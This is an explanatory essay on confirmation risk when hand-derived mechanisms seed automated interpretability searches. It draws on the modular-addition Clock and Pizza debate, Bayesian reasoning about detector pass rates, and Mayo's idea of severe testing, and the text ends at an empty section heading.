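# Confirmation risk when hand-derived hypotheses seed automated interpretability

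## How is a mechanism found by hand turned into an automated search?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their answers. Researchers do much of this work by hand, taking one network, usually a small one with a single task, and testing its parts until they can describe the computation from input to output. To find out whether other networks do the task the same way without repeating the handwork, they write software that looks for the mechanism they already know. That software can check only for what they wrote into it, so it may repeatedly report matches in networks that compute the answer differently or do much more than the description covers. This danger is called confirmation risk, and its size depends on the details of the search.

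### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. An input, such as a sentence or an arithmetic problem, is converted to numbers and passes through a series of stages called layers, which produce a score, or logit, for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit. Weights are the multipliers in this calculation. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the numbers that each part of the network produces for a particular input, so they change from input to input. The smallest part is the neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative totals with zero, and outputs one number.

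Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in its input as tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or single digits, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token's position. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes what share of information to draw from every position, and the shares add up to one. Blocks of neurons then transform the list at each position separately. Heads and neuron blocks both add their output to the running list, so researchers can treat the whole computation as a sum of contributions from individual parts (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

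A mechanism is the internal computation by which a network produces a given behaviour. A circuit is a hypothesis about which of the network's parts and connections carry out that computation. Researchers test it by ablation. They replace a part's activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input, and measure how much the output suffers. They can also keep the circuit and ablate everything else. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely this ablated network reproduces the full network's output. Circuits are seldom perfectly faithful. Barez and colleagues put the typical figure at 60 to 80 percent of the variance in behaviour.

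### Five steps, with an invented template

Researchers first analyse one network by hand and write the finding down as a template. They then turn the template into a detector, run it on many networks, and summarise the results. For example, a lab might use this pipeline on a hundred small transformers that it has trained, each from different random starting weights, to read four numbers and output the largest.

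A researcher examines one of the hundred networks and finds a head in the last layer that attends almost entirely to the largest number and copies it to the output. Ablating the head drops accuracy from 99 percent to about 25 percent, which is chance among four options. This explanation may still depend partly on which network the researcher chose and when they stopped investigating, even though it looks complete. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue that the field has commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions. They add that papers tend to report the final description and leave out the rounds of guessing and testing that led to it.

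Next, the researcher has to rewrite the account as a template, a description that software can search for. "One head finds the largest number and copies it" becomes two checkable claims, that some head draws mainly on the largest number and that the model gets the answer wrong without that head. The template leaves out anything that can't be stated this way. For example, the researcher may have noticed that earlier layers altered the numbers before the head drew on them, but omitted this because they couldn't say how.

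The detector turns the claims into numerical tests. For each head, it averages the share of attention given to the largest number over a thousand test lists. A network fits if some head scores above 0.8 and ablating that head at least halves accuracy. Neither test measures the earlier layers or the neurons. The threshold also forces a yes-or-no answer, though networks may differ by degree. For example, a network might have two copying heads, one that works when the largest number is in the first half of the list and another that works when it is in the second half. Each would average roughly 0.5, so the network would fail.

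Before running the detector on the other networks, the lab removes those that do the task badly, say the 20 with accuracy under 99 percent. Of the 80 that remain, 68 fit the mechanism found by hand. Removing networks that can't do the task is reasonable, because they have no working mechanism for it. But a network that is right 95 percent of the time does have one, and it may make errors because its mechanism differs from the one found by hand.

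The summary therefore says that 85 percent of accurate networks find the maximum with a copying head, with a mean share of 0.93. That percentage does not count the 20 excluded networks. The mean is also consistent with a head that fails whenever the top two numbers are close, such as 97 and 98, while another part of the network settles those cases. Sharkey and colleagues point to a real counterpart in work by Miller and others, who found circuits that approximate a network's average performance on a task well but its performance on individual examples poorly.

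### A pipeline that researchers have built

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), Quirke and Barez worked out how a one-layer transformer adds five-digit numbers, then trained a second one with a different random seed, training algorithm and answer format. Ablation showed the same division of labour in both networks. Both could carry a one into the next column, but neither could pass a carry along several columns. Quirke and Barez concluded that the two networks used essentially the same algorithm.

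Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, scaled this up to 46 networks, nearly all with two or more layers. From the accurate ones they derived an algorithm that handles long carries by classifying each pair of digits by its sum. A sum of 8 or less gives no carry, 10 or more gives a carry, and exactly 9 is uncertain because it depends on the column to the right. In 555 + 448, the tens and hundreds columns both sum to 9, so both are uncertain until the units column (5 + 8) produces a carry. That carry passes through both columns, so the answer begins with a 1.

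The software then searched every network for parts that fit. A candidate had to use the right digits, sit at a valid position, show the three classes in its activations where the algorithm required them, and come after the parts whose results it needed. The six-digit network alone had to satisfy more than 30 such ordering constraints. Ablation also had to confirm each candidate. Of the 46 networks, 29 met the accuracy threshold of fewer than ten errors in a million questions. Of those, 27 did addition, alone or with subtraction, and the search found the same basic structure in all 27.

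That strongly supports the skeleton being present, but it doesn't show that the map was complete. To test completeness, Quirke and colleagues ablated every part not on the map. On a five-digit addition network, the mapped parts kept 94 percent of the accuracy, while a random set of the same size kept none. On a six-digit network that both added and subtracted, addition kept 89 percent, but subtraction kept only about half when the answer was positive and 37 percent when it was negative. The map lacked attention heads that could compensate for one another. Removing any one of them changed almost nothing, so a search that ablated parts one at a time had missed them. Putting back about ten such parts restored subtraction to at least 94 percent.

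The team found the gap only because they ran a second kind of test, which did not depend on the detector. They ran it on a handful of networks, with one seed for each, so for most of the 27 the claim still rests on the search and the ablations.

### Three errors

Confirmation risk is the risk that a pipeline reports support for its template in networks where the template is wrong or incomplete. The name echoes confirmation bias, which *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines as the tendency to seek evidence that supports a belief over evidence that challenges it. The paper uses a classic psychology test in which the subject proposes triples of numbers, learns whether each one obeys a hidden rule, and tries to guess the rule. Someone who suspects "even numbers in order" and proposes only 2-4-6 and 10-12-14 will hear "yes" every time, even if the rule is "any increasing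 numbers". A pipeline can likewise keep confirming a wrong template, even if the people who built it are unbiased, because its detector measures nothing that would differ under a rival mechanism.

The most obvious error is accepting a wrong template. In some of the 68 networks that fit the template, a head may draw on the largest number while the answer reaches the output by another route. The ablation test should catch this, but setting a head's output to zero can give later layers inputs unlike any in training, which may be enough to ruin the answer even if the head doesn't carry it.

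A template can be correct but incomplete. In some of the 68 networks, earlier layers might compare the numbers in pairs and tag the winner, so that the copying head only follows the tag. The detector gives these networks the same score as ones where the head does the comparing. Anyone who used the template to predict what happens with a longer list, or which part to repair after a fault, could be badly wrong.

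The remaining error is the opposite one, counting one mechanism as two. A report might list the network with two copying heads under "alternative mechanisms" because it failed the detector, even though "heads copy the largest number to the output" describes it well. Modular addition (sums that wrap round, like hours on a clock) provides a disputed real case. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argues that two supposedly distinct mechanisms for it are one. Such cases are difficult partly because whether two mechanisms count as the same depends on how finely one describes them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a standard graph-search procedure, which stays the same whether the programmer stores the pending items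 in a linked list or a queue, even though the machine code differs.

Tuning the threshold can't remove both errors, because reducing one increases the other. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.4 admits the two-head network, but also any network whose heads draw on large numbers for some unrelated reason. It would help to test a prediction that the template makes and its rivals do not. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues for roughly this standard, that interpretability claims should be open to disproof, and judges that many current mechanistic interpretations fall short of it.

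### Why expect one template to fit many networks?

The usual justification for basing an automated search on a mechanism found by hand is the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data learn similar mechanisms. If it is true, one careful analysis can be reused across many similar networks. This is attractive because, as *MechRL* (2026) points out, manual analysis does not scale and most automated searches start from scratch for every new behaviour.

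Barez and colleagues separate a weak version, on which networks converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from a strong one, on which their internal representations converge too. They find the weak version better supported and call the similarity scores behind the strong version fragile. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) is more optimistic about representations. It collects evidence of similar ones across training datasets, training objectives, and even vision and language, and suggests that structure in the data may be the common cause. But two networks can encode numbers alike and then do different things with them, so similar representations would not show that a template from one network fits another.

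A pipeline may need more universality than its designers realise. Weak universality isn't enough if the detector checks which layer a part sits in or what shape its activations take. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that process computer code, found that the same concepts had dedicated circuitry in both models it compared, but the models processed those concepts at different depths and built up the circuits differently over layers. With only two models, the study can't establish what caused these differences. Still, a template that specified a layer in the first model would have failed on the second and suggested a different mechanism.

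This reasoning can also be circular. Researchers expect the template to fit because they find universality plausible, and a high match rate then looks like evidence for universality. The match rate supports universality only to the extent that the detector would have rejected networks with a rival mechanism.

### Starting from learned features instead

Sharkey and colleagues describe two broad approaches to interpretability. One starts with a role and looks for parts of the network that fill it, while the other breaks the network into parts and then asks what each part does. A template pipeline may well begin with a hand analysis that takes the second approach, but from the detector onwards it takes the first. It therefore shares the limit they note for searches with predefined concepts, which find only what someone was already looking for.

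The most popular tool for breaking a network into parts is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of the one they are studying. It takes a list of activations *h*, converts it into a much longer list *z* in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds the original from *z*. Training minimises

‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where *D*(*z*) is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises poor rebuilding; the second, with a strength set by λ, penalises large or numerous non-zero entries. Each entry of *z* then serves as a learned feature. The reason for the longer list is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which suggests that networks pack in more features than they have neurons. In the standard pipeline that Barez and colleagues describe, a language model reads passages on which a feature is strongly active and writes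 a description of it. A second model uses the description to predict the feature's activity on new text, and the match between prediction and reality gives the description its score.

Since nobody has to name a feature in advance, this route can find things that no template covers, but it can also miss things. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features. When reconstructed activations replaced the real ones, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. They also report that autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while ones trained on chat transcripts had it. The choice of training text can therefore hide a feature, much as the choice of template can hide a mechanism. Even once the features are listed, a person or program still has to work out how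 they interact to identify a mechanism.

The term "automated interpretability" now covers both routes. Barez and colleagues define it as the attempt to replace human analysis with automated pipelines, on the assumption that human effort is the bottleneck. They warn that one systematic error in the explaining model can spread to everything it analyses. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez favours systems that state and test explicit hypotheses over systems that learn from very large training sets to translate activations into words. Critics can at least challenge an explicit hypothesis. But problems arise when the hand-derived explanation is also the standard for judging the automated system's results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that, even for AI agents that design their own experiments, apparent agreement with human-written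 explanations can mask deeper problems.

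## What happened when an explanation of modular addition was tested on other networks?

In 2023, researchers worked out by hand how a small transformer performs modular addition. Later that year, a second team studied similar networks and found that many seemed to use a different mechanism. In 2025, a third team re-examined both kinds of network and argued that they use the same mechanism. Each team's conclusions depended a good deal on what it measured and which networks it left out.

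### The Clock

In addition modulo *p*, sums wrap round at *p*, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that their transformer turned the numbers into angles and added the angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this mechanism the Clock and described it step by step.

The network begins by turning each number into a point on a circle, its embedding. The number *a* becomes (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*. The whole number *k* is the circle's frequency. With *k* = 1, consecutive numbers sit side by side, and with *k* = 3 each number sits three places further round than the one before. The network then multiplies the coordinates of the two points together, which adds their angles:

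cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb* = cos *w*(*a* + *b*)

sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb* = sin *w*(*a* + *b*)

These are the coordinates of the point for the sum. To score a candidate answer *c*, the network multiplies them by the matching coordinates of *c*'s own point and adds the results:

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a* + *b*) sin *wc* = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

This is the logit that *c* receives from the circle, and it peaks at 1 when *c* is the correct answer. For example, for 10 + 15 modulo 59 with *k* = 1, each step round the circle is about 6.1 degrees. The inputs are at 61.0 and 91.5 degrees. These angles add up to 152.5 degrees, which is the angle of 25, so 25 gets a logit of 1. Its neighbours 24 and 26 get 0.994. A network can widen this narrow gap by using several circles with different frequencies, on which 24 and 26 lie further from 25.

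The Clock requires some part of the network to multiply one input by the other. Attention can do this because a head scales what it copies from each position by an attention weight that also depends on the input.

### The Pizza

Zhong and colleagues wanted to know what a network would do if its attention could not multiply, so they trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. In the other, they fixed the attention so that both positions always received equal weight. This second network could only add the two embeddings before passing them to its neurons. It still learned the task, and its embeddings still formed circles.

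Their explanation is that it works with the midpoint between the two points. By standard identities for adding cosines and sines, the midpoint is

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The lines for different sums divide the disc into thin slices, hence the name Pizza. The angle of the line is only half the angle of the sum, so the network has to double it. Absolute values can do that approximately, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| never differs from cos 2*t* by more than about 0.17. Neurons that replace negative totals with zero can easily compute absolute values. Subtracting the absolute value of the midpoint's second coordinate from that of its first gives roughly

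|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos *w*(*a* + *b*)

The same calculation on axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. Comparing this pair of numbers with a candidate's point, as in the Clock, produces the Pizza logit:

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The only change from the Clock formula is the factor in front, which depends on how far apart the inputs are. For 10 + 15, the factor is 0.965 and makes little difference. But 10 and 39 are 177 degrees apart, nearly opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre and the factor is only 0.027.

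| Sum modulo 59 | Method | Logit of the correct answer | Logit of its neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 15 = 25 | Clock | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| 10 + 15 = 25 | Pizza | 0.965 | 0.959 |
| 10 + 39 = 49 | Clock | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| 10 + 39 = 49 | Pizza | 0.0266 | 0.0265 |

On this circle, Pizza barely separates 49 from any other answer, and a small error elsewhere in the network could change the result. Other circles compensate, because two numbers that are opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at another. The constant-attention network's main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44, where the factors for 10 and 39 are 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39 respectively. The network got every sum right with all six of its circles, but only 32.8 percent with one circle left in its embeddings.

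### Evidence for two mechanisms

Zhong and colleagues isolated each of the three main circles in the constant-attention network and compared both formulas with all 205,379 logits. For each circle, Pizza explained about 99 percent of the variance and Clock about 75 percent. The two formulas are so alike that Clock would explain roughly 80 percent of the variance even in a network that followed Pizza exactly. A team that knew only the Clock might therefore have accepted it, reported 75 percent and attributed the rest to noise, especially since 75 percent is within the range Barez and colleagues give as typical for circuits.

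Zhong and colleagues devised two metrics to sort networks automatically. One of them, gradient symmetricity, is the average cosine similarity between the effect on a logit of slightly changing *a*'s embedding and the effect of slightly changing *b*'s. It equals 100 percent when the two effects always match. They match in the Pizza algorithm because it adds the embeddings first, but generally differ in the Clock, where each input multiplies the other. The constant-attention network scored 99.37 percent and the ordinary one 33.36 percent.

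Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference *a* − *b*. It is the average spread of these logits among input pairs with the same difference, divided by their spread over all pairs, so it would be 0 if the difference alone determined the logit. The constant-attention network scored 0.17, and the ordinary one 0.85. Zhong and colleagues treated scores up to about 0.4 as typical of Pizza and higher scores as typical of Clock.

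Tests that isolated single circles supported the same conclusion. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero for certain values of *a* − *b*, while the ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on *a* − *b*. But the ordinary network did not match the Clock perfectly. On a single circle, its logits for correct answers varied with the sum *a* + *b*, which the Clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues guessed that the network performed the final comparison imprecisely.

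They then trained many networks that mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions, and varied the width, which is the length of the list of numbers kept for each token. Networks with a high share of ordinary attention tended to use Clock and those with a low share tended to use Pizza, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention before they switched to Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggested that extra width helps the other layers more than it helps attention. Even fully ordinary attention did not guarantee Clock. After several tries at a width of 1,024, they found a network with fully ordinary attention that met both criteria for Pizza.

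A researcher who trained only networks like Nanda's and searched them for the Clock might never have found the Pizza. Zhong and colleagues found it because they changed the architecture and noticed that the outputs no longer fitted the Clock.

### What the filter removed

That comparison included only networks that scored at least 99.5 percent on a measure called circularity. To calculate it, Zhong and colleagues took the four directions in which a network's embeddings varied most, known as principal components, measured how closely each one followed a wave of a single frequency, and averaged the four results.

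Most networks failed the test. Among one-layer transformers that added perfectly on held-out sums, only 34.31 percent passed. The figures for transformers with two, three and four layers were 9.95, 11.55 and 6.08 percent. So the finding that networks use Clock, Pizza or a blend of them applies to about a third of the one-layer networks and roughly a tenth of the deeper ones.

Zhong and colleagues published these percentages, also plotted the one-layer results without the filter, and left the networks it removed for later study. In some of those networks the embeddings lay along a line, and in others they formed looping three-dimensional curves. The number of networks removed is not a count of new mechanisms, because the cutoff was strict and a network at 99 percent may work just like one at 99.6. The filter also checked only the embeddings, and a network with untidy embeddings could still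 do the same calculation later in the network.

Zhong and colleagues also trained some simpler networks with no attention, including one that concatenated the two embeddings instead of adding them. This design produced circles less often and had very high distance irrelevance. When circles did form, the logits looked similar to the Clock's but not the same. They did not explain these networks either, and this odd result became important in 2025.

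### One algorithm for both

In May 2025, McCracken and colleagues started from single neurons instead of whole-network outputs. Their simple-neuron model holds that the total input to a neuron is

cos(*w*(*a* − *s*)) + cos(*w*(*b* − *t*))

where *s* and *t* are shifts, or phases, particular to that neuron. The neuron's outgoing weight to each candidate *c* is proportional to cos(*w*(*c* − *s* − *t*)). It is therefore most active when *a* is near *s* and *b* is near *t*, and it adds most to the logits of answers near *s* + *t*.

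"Near" here means near on the circle for that neuron's frequency. Modulo 59 with frequency 3, moving from 0 to 20 goes round the circle once and one place further, so 0 and 20 are neighbours. McCracken and colleagues call the run 19, 39, 0, 20, 40 an approximate coset, a set of numbers that the neuron responds to in almost the same way. The responses are identical in an exact coset, such as the multiples of 6 for a neuron with frequency 11 modulo 66.

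The algorithm they propose resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the approximate version, the neurons of each frequency narrow the answer to a different approximate coset, and the correct sum scores well on all of them. On this account, Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm. McCracken and colleagues extend the idea to networks trained on permutations, whose workings are also disputed.

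The theory makes a testable prediction that, if networks choose frequencies at random, the number they need to score the right answer well above wrong ones should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. The natural logarithm of 59 is about 4, and earlier studies of networks with learned embeddings had found three to seven frequencies. McCracken and colleagues trained networks on moduli from single digits to several thousand, and a logarithmic curve closely fitted the number of frequencies in constant-attention transformers, ordinary transformers and networks without attention.

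They also tested the neurons directly. They trained 6,000 networks, 500 for each of the same three designs at each of four widths. In the vast majority of cases, a single frequency described a neuron's input well. Some neurons in narrower networks had a weaker second frequency, which faded as width increased. In a separate test, they replaced neurons with the fitted waves and checked whether accuracy stayed at 100 percent. A large share of training settings passed, which required all ten networks in a setting to pass. Transformers with more than one layer needed an extra term in their later layers that depends directly on the sum *a* + *b*.

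This is good evidence that single-frequency neurons are common and sufficient. The claim about approximate cosets adds less than it seems to, because any run of neighbouring numbers counts as an approximate coset, whatever its length. A neuron that follows a cosine wave is therefore bound to be active on one. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that their proof is short because the definition is so powerful. The explanation is tested by the fits and replacements, and finding approximate cosets afterwards does not confirm it a second time.

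### The disc and the torus

In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used the simple-neuron model to work out what shape the activations must form. They took all the neurons in the first layer that share a frequency and treated their combined inputs for each pair (*a*, *b*) as one point in space. If each neuron has equal phases for its two inputs, its total can be rewritten as

(cos *wa* + cos *wb*) cos *φ* − (sin *wa* + sin *wb*) sin *φ*

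where *φ* is the shared phase. Only the two quantities in brackets depend on the input. However many neurons there are, their totals contain only these two numbers, which are the coordinates of the two embeddings added together. The points for all input pairs therefore fill a flat disc, just as they do in the Pizza.

If the phases are independent, the neurons preserve cos *wa*, sin *wa*, cos *wb* and sin *wb*. The points then lie on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, with one direction around it for each input. Adding matching coordinates flattens the torus into the disc, so the paper treats the two as members of one family. The Clock's version, in which the first layer already receives a clean circle of sums, cannot arise under these assumptions. The paper concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

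The most direct evidence comes from the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as typical examples of Pizza and Clock. For one frequency in each, two dimensions accounted for over 99 percent of the variation in the first layer's inputs, and those inputs formed the same disc in both networks. Activity in the supposed Clock network was also strongest when *a* and *b* were close together, although this dependence on distance was meant to identify a Pizza. Networks that joined the embeddings end to end formed a torus, which may well explain the design that Zhong and colleagues had set aside.

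Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then examined many more one-layer networks. The main text gives the total as 703 across four designs, while an appendix gives 703 for each design. For every neuron, they recorded the pair (*a*, *b*) that activated it most, which shows whether its phases are equal. On a measure of the gap between two distributions, where 0 means identical, constant-attention and ordinary transformers differed by 0.02 to 0.03, while both differed from the end-to-end design by about 0.2. In networks with up to three layers, trained from 100 random seeds each, they counted the holes in the shapes formed by the activations. In both kinds of transformer, the first layer's activations mostly formed a disc, and those of later layers formed discs or circles. Some of those discs may have been rings, because the software tends to miss small holes.

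The similarity has limits. When the team recalculated the two older metrics over every possible combination of inputs and candidate answers, the two kinds of transformer overlapped on both. But the gap between them on gradient symmetricity was 0.78, which is labelled a very strong difference in the accompanying table. That is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that they are "very close to each other under all metrics". Some first-layer neurons in the ordinary transformers also contained a term that depends directly on *a* + *b*. The team attributes this to attention acting as a weak extra source of non-linearity, and it looks like a small amount of the multiplication that the Clock requires.

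The published Clock network had behaved very differently when Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle. The 2025 explanation is that ordinary-attention networks vary in how well their frequencies compensate for one another and in how far their neurons' phases depart from equality. Only unequal phases could explain the single-circle result, since an isolated circle has no others to compensate for it. The evidence therefore supports a largely shared first-layer geometry, with differences of degree that can noticeably change the output. Whether this makes Clock and Pizza one mechanism depends on the purpose, since someone predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong would still want to know which description fits it better.

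### Is the simple neuron a template too?

*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, by the same group, describes the case as fully resolved in its abstract. But the simple neuron is also a template, so it has the same confirmation risk as the Clock.

The risk varies from test to test. Replacing neurons with fitted waves can expose a wrong hypothesis, since accuracy will drop if the waves leave out something important. Recording the input pair that activates a neuron most is a much weaker test. Every neuron has such a pair, so the method returns two phases even for a neuron that does not follow a cosine wave. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues assumed the simple-neuron model at this step because noise made direct fitting unreliable. The step can distinguish equal phases from unequal ones, but it cannot show that the model is wrong.

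A template can pass even the replacement test when its details are wrong. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks without attention to add modulo 97 and examined the weights leading into each neuron. Across 15 random seeds, the weights were close to square waves, which jump between a high and a low value, rather than smooth cosines. A cosine captures about 81 percent of the variance of a perfect square wave, so a lenient test of fit would accept a cosine. When Swaroop replaced all the weights with ideal cosines, average accuracy was 99.96 percent, against 99.98 percent for the original networks, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

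The choice of wave did matter in networks that had not learned to generalise. Swaroop rebuilt copies saved just after they had memorised their training data, when they got almost no held-out sums right, and square input waves consistently beat cosines. The same happened in fully trained networks whose training data contained many wrong labels. With 30 percent of labels corrupted, the networks got only 0.4 percent of held-out sums right. Rebuilding them with square input waves and cosine output waves raised this to 95.8 percent, clearly better than using cosines throughout. The exact shape of the wave was wrong, but the broader account held. Nearly all the neurons that mattered had one dominant frequency, and their output phase equalled the sum of their two input phases, as the simple-neuron model requires.

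Other work from 2026 supports the model in narrower settings. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found single-frequency cosine neurons in every training run of a two-layer network adding modulo 23. Their design adds the two inputs before they reach the neurons, which forces the phases to be equal, so the result cannot distinguish the disc from the torus. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if single-frequency neurons instead have independent random phases, the network's probability of giving the correct sum approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. The torus is therefore a workable solution, but the proof does not show how often training produces it.

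These results don't show what the networks removed by the circularity filter were doing. The simple-neuron model may well cover many of them, because it requires a wave in each neuron's total input but doesn't require the embeddings to form tidy circles. McCracken and colleagues found that the embedding values changed with the number of examples per training step, while the core structure seemed to stay the same. Plotting waves of different frequencies against one another also produces looping curves. Embeddings that lie along a line are harder to reconcile with the model.

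Fitting simple neurons to a sample of the rejected networks would be the obvious check. The main tests in both 2025 papers instead used newly trained networks, with smaller training batches and a different penalty on large weights. Either difference could affect how often circles form. The papers took only two networks from Zhong and colleagues, the published examples of Pizza and Clock, and both have a circularity of about 99.8 percent.

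The exclusions are easy to miss when later work cites the result. In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) call the circular arrangement "a robust empirical regularity" and cite Zhong and colleagues among the studies that found it, although about two thirds of the one-layer networks in Zhong and colleagues' study failed the test for circularity.

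## Why can a wrong or partial explanation pass its tests?

Swaroop's networks stayed almost perfectly accurate when cosine weights replaced their real weights, which were closer to square waves. Any template can pass a test despite being wrong in a similar way. Passing supports a template only to the extent that networks producing the same behaviour through a different computation would have failed.

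### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. Write T for the claim that a network uses the template's mechanism and R for the claim that it uses some rival. After a pass, the probability of T is

P(T | pass) = P(pass | T) P(T) / [P(pass | T) P(T) + P(pass | R) P(R)]

Suppose a researcher starts out 70 percent confident in the template, and the detector passes 95 percent of the networks that have the mechanism. If it also passes 80 percent of networks with a rival mechanism, a pass should raise the researcher's confidence to 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.240), or about 73 percent. If it passes only 5 percent of those networks, a pass should raise confidence to 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.015), or about 98 percent.

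| Rivals that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73% | 37% |
| 50% | 82% | 19% |
| 5% | 98% | 11% |

In the top row, a pass adds only three or four points and a fail removes 33, so with a detector this lenient, a fail is much stronger evidence against a template than a pass is for it.

The researcher can estimate the 95 percent from networks already analysed by hand. The pass rate for rivals is harder to estimate, because that requires networks known to work differently, and R also includes mechanisms that nobody has thought of. For modular addition, unusually, researchers can calculate the rate for one rival. The Clock formula explains about 80 percent of the variance in a pure Pizza network, so a detector with a 70 percent threshold would pass every such network, and one with a 95 percent threshold would pass none.

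### Looking only for a yes

The guessing game with number triples comes from Wason's *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). Only six of the 29 participants found the rule, "increasing numbers", without first announcing a wrong one. Participants mostly tried triples they expected to fit.

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this habit the positive test strategy and argue that it is often sensible, particularly when the property is rare. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 10,000 have a disease, and a doctor's hypothesis picks out 100 people, 60 of them correctly. Examining someone on the doctor's list has a 40 percent chance of exposing an error, compared with about 0.4 percent for someone not on it, because the 40 missed patients are scattered among 9,900 people.

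Testing only triples that fit the guess fails when the true rule is broader, because those triples all fit the rule too. Someone who suspects "even numbers in order" would discover the mistake at once by trying 2-4-7.

A lab that builds a detector from its own template can easily keep confirming a guess that is too narrow. It guesses that networks pass when they have the mechanism the researcher described, but they may pass whenever some head meets the detector's criteria. Networks like the one the lab started from will pass under either rule, so testing only those can't reveal the error. The lab also has to test networks that it knows lack the mechanism and see whether they pass.

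Klayman and Ha's reasoning favors testing expected passes when passes are rare, but here they are usually common. In the invented example, 68 of 80 networks passed, and Quirke and colleagues found their structure in all 27. If 80 percent of networks pass and the lab expects about that many to, Klayman and Ha's reasoning favors testing the expected failures instead. Each group then contains about the same number of wrong predictions, but the group expected to fail is a quarter of the size, so a network in it is about four times as likely to produce a surprise.

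Klayman and Ha also describe a version of Wason's game that people found much easier. Instead of answering yes or no, the experimenters called triples that fitted the rule DAX and all others MED. Participants tried even fewer triples that they expected to break the rule, but they treated DAX and MED as two rules and looked for examples of both. A lab could similarly write a second template for the most plausible rival explanation, much as Zhong and colleagues compared the Clock and Pizza formulas on the same logits.

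### Severe testing

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has turned the same idea into a general standard for evidence. In *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025), she requires that the data agree with the hypothesis and that the hypothesis very probably would not have passed so well if it were false. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2018), she calls a result that meets only the first requirement "bad evidence, no test".

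Her book illustrates this with clinical trials at Duke University that were meant to match cancer patients to the right chemotherapy. A student warned that the developers of the prediction model had removed over half of the original samples and kept those that fitted it best. When outside researchers kept the training and test data separate, the model's predictions were no better than chance. One of the developers replied that the researchers had not used his method. But his method was very unlikely to show that the model was unreliable, so its agreement with the model was only weak evidence that the model worked.

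Mayo notes that a test is severe only if it would probably have found the flaws in a claim, however sincerely the tester looked for them. The copying-head detector ignores the earlier layers, so it would probably pass a network even if those layers did the comparing. The claim that the head itself finds the maximum has therefore not been severely tested, though the claim that the network depends on the head may have passed a severe test.

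Mayo also warns that ruling out one rival explanation does not rule out the others. A white swan refutes "all swans are black", but it is poor evidence that exactly 90 percent of swans are white. Interpretability tests that use networks with random weights have a similar limit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such tests because many popular methods produce plausible explanations even for random networks. The title refers to a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Passing such a test is worthwhile, but the paper itself calls it a low bar. A template can fit trained networks far better than random ones and still be wrong about how the trained ones work.

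Mayo objects to Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two named hypotheses. The calculation above avoids the swan problem only because R stands for every rival at once. She also objects that a Bayes factor doesn't account for how researchers arrived at the hypothesis. If a lab tried twenty thresholds and reported the one with the most matches, she would count the result as weaker evidence than the same match rate at a threshold chosen beforehand. This seems right for a pipeline, though a Bayesian could reach a similar conclusion by including the threshold search in the calculation.

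### A thousand networks

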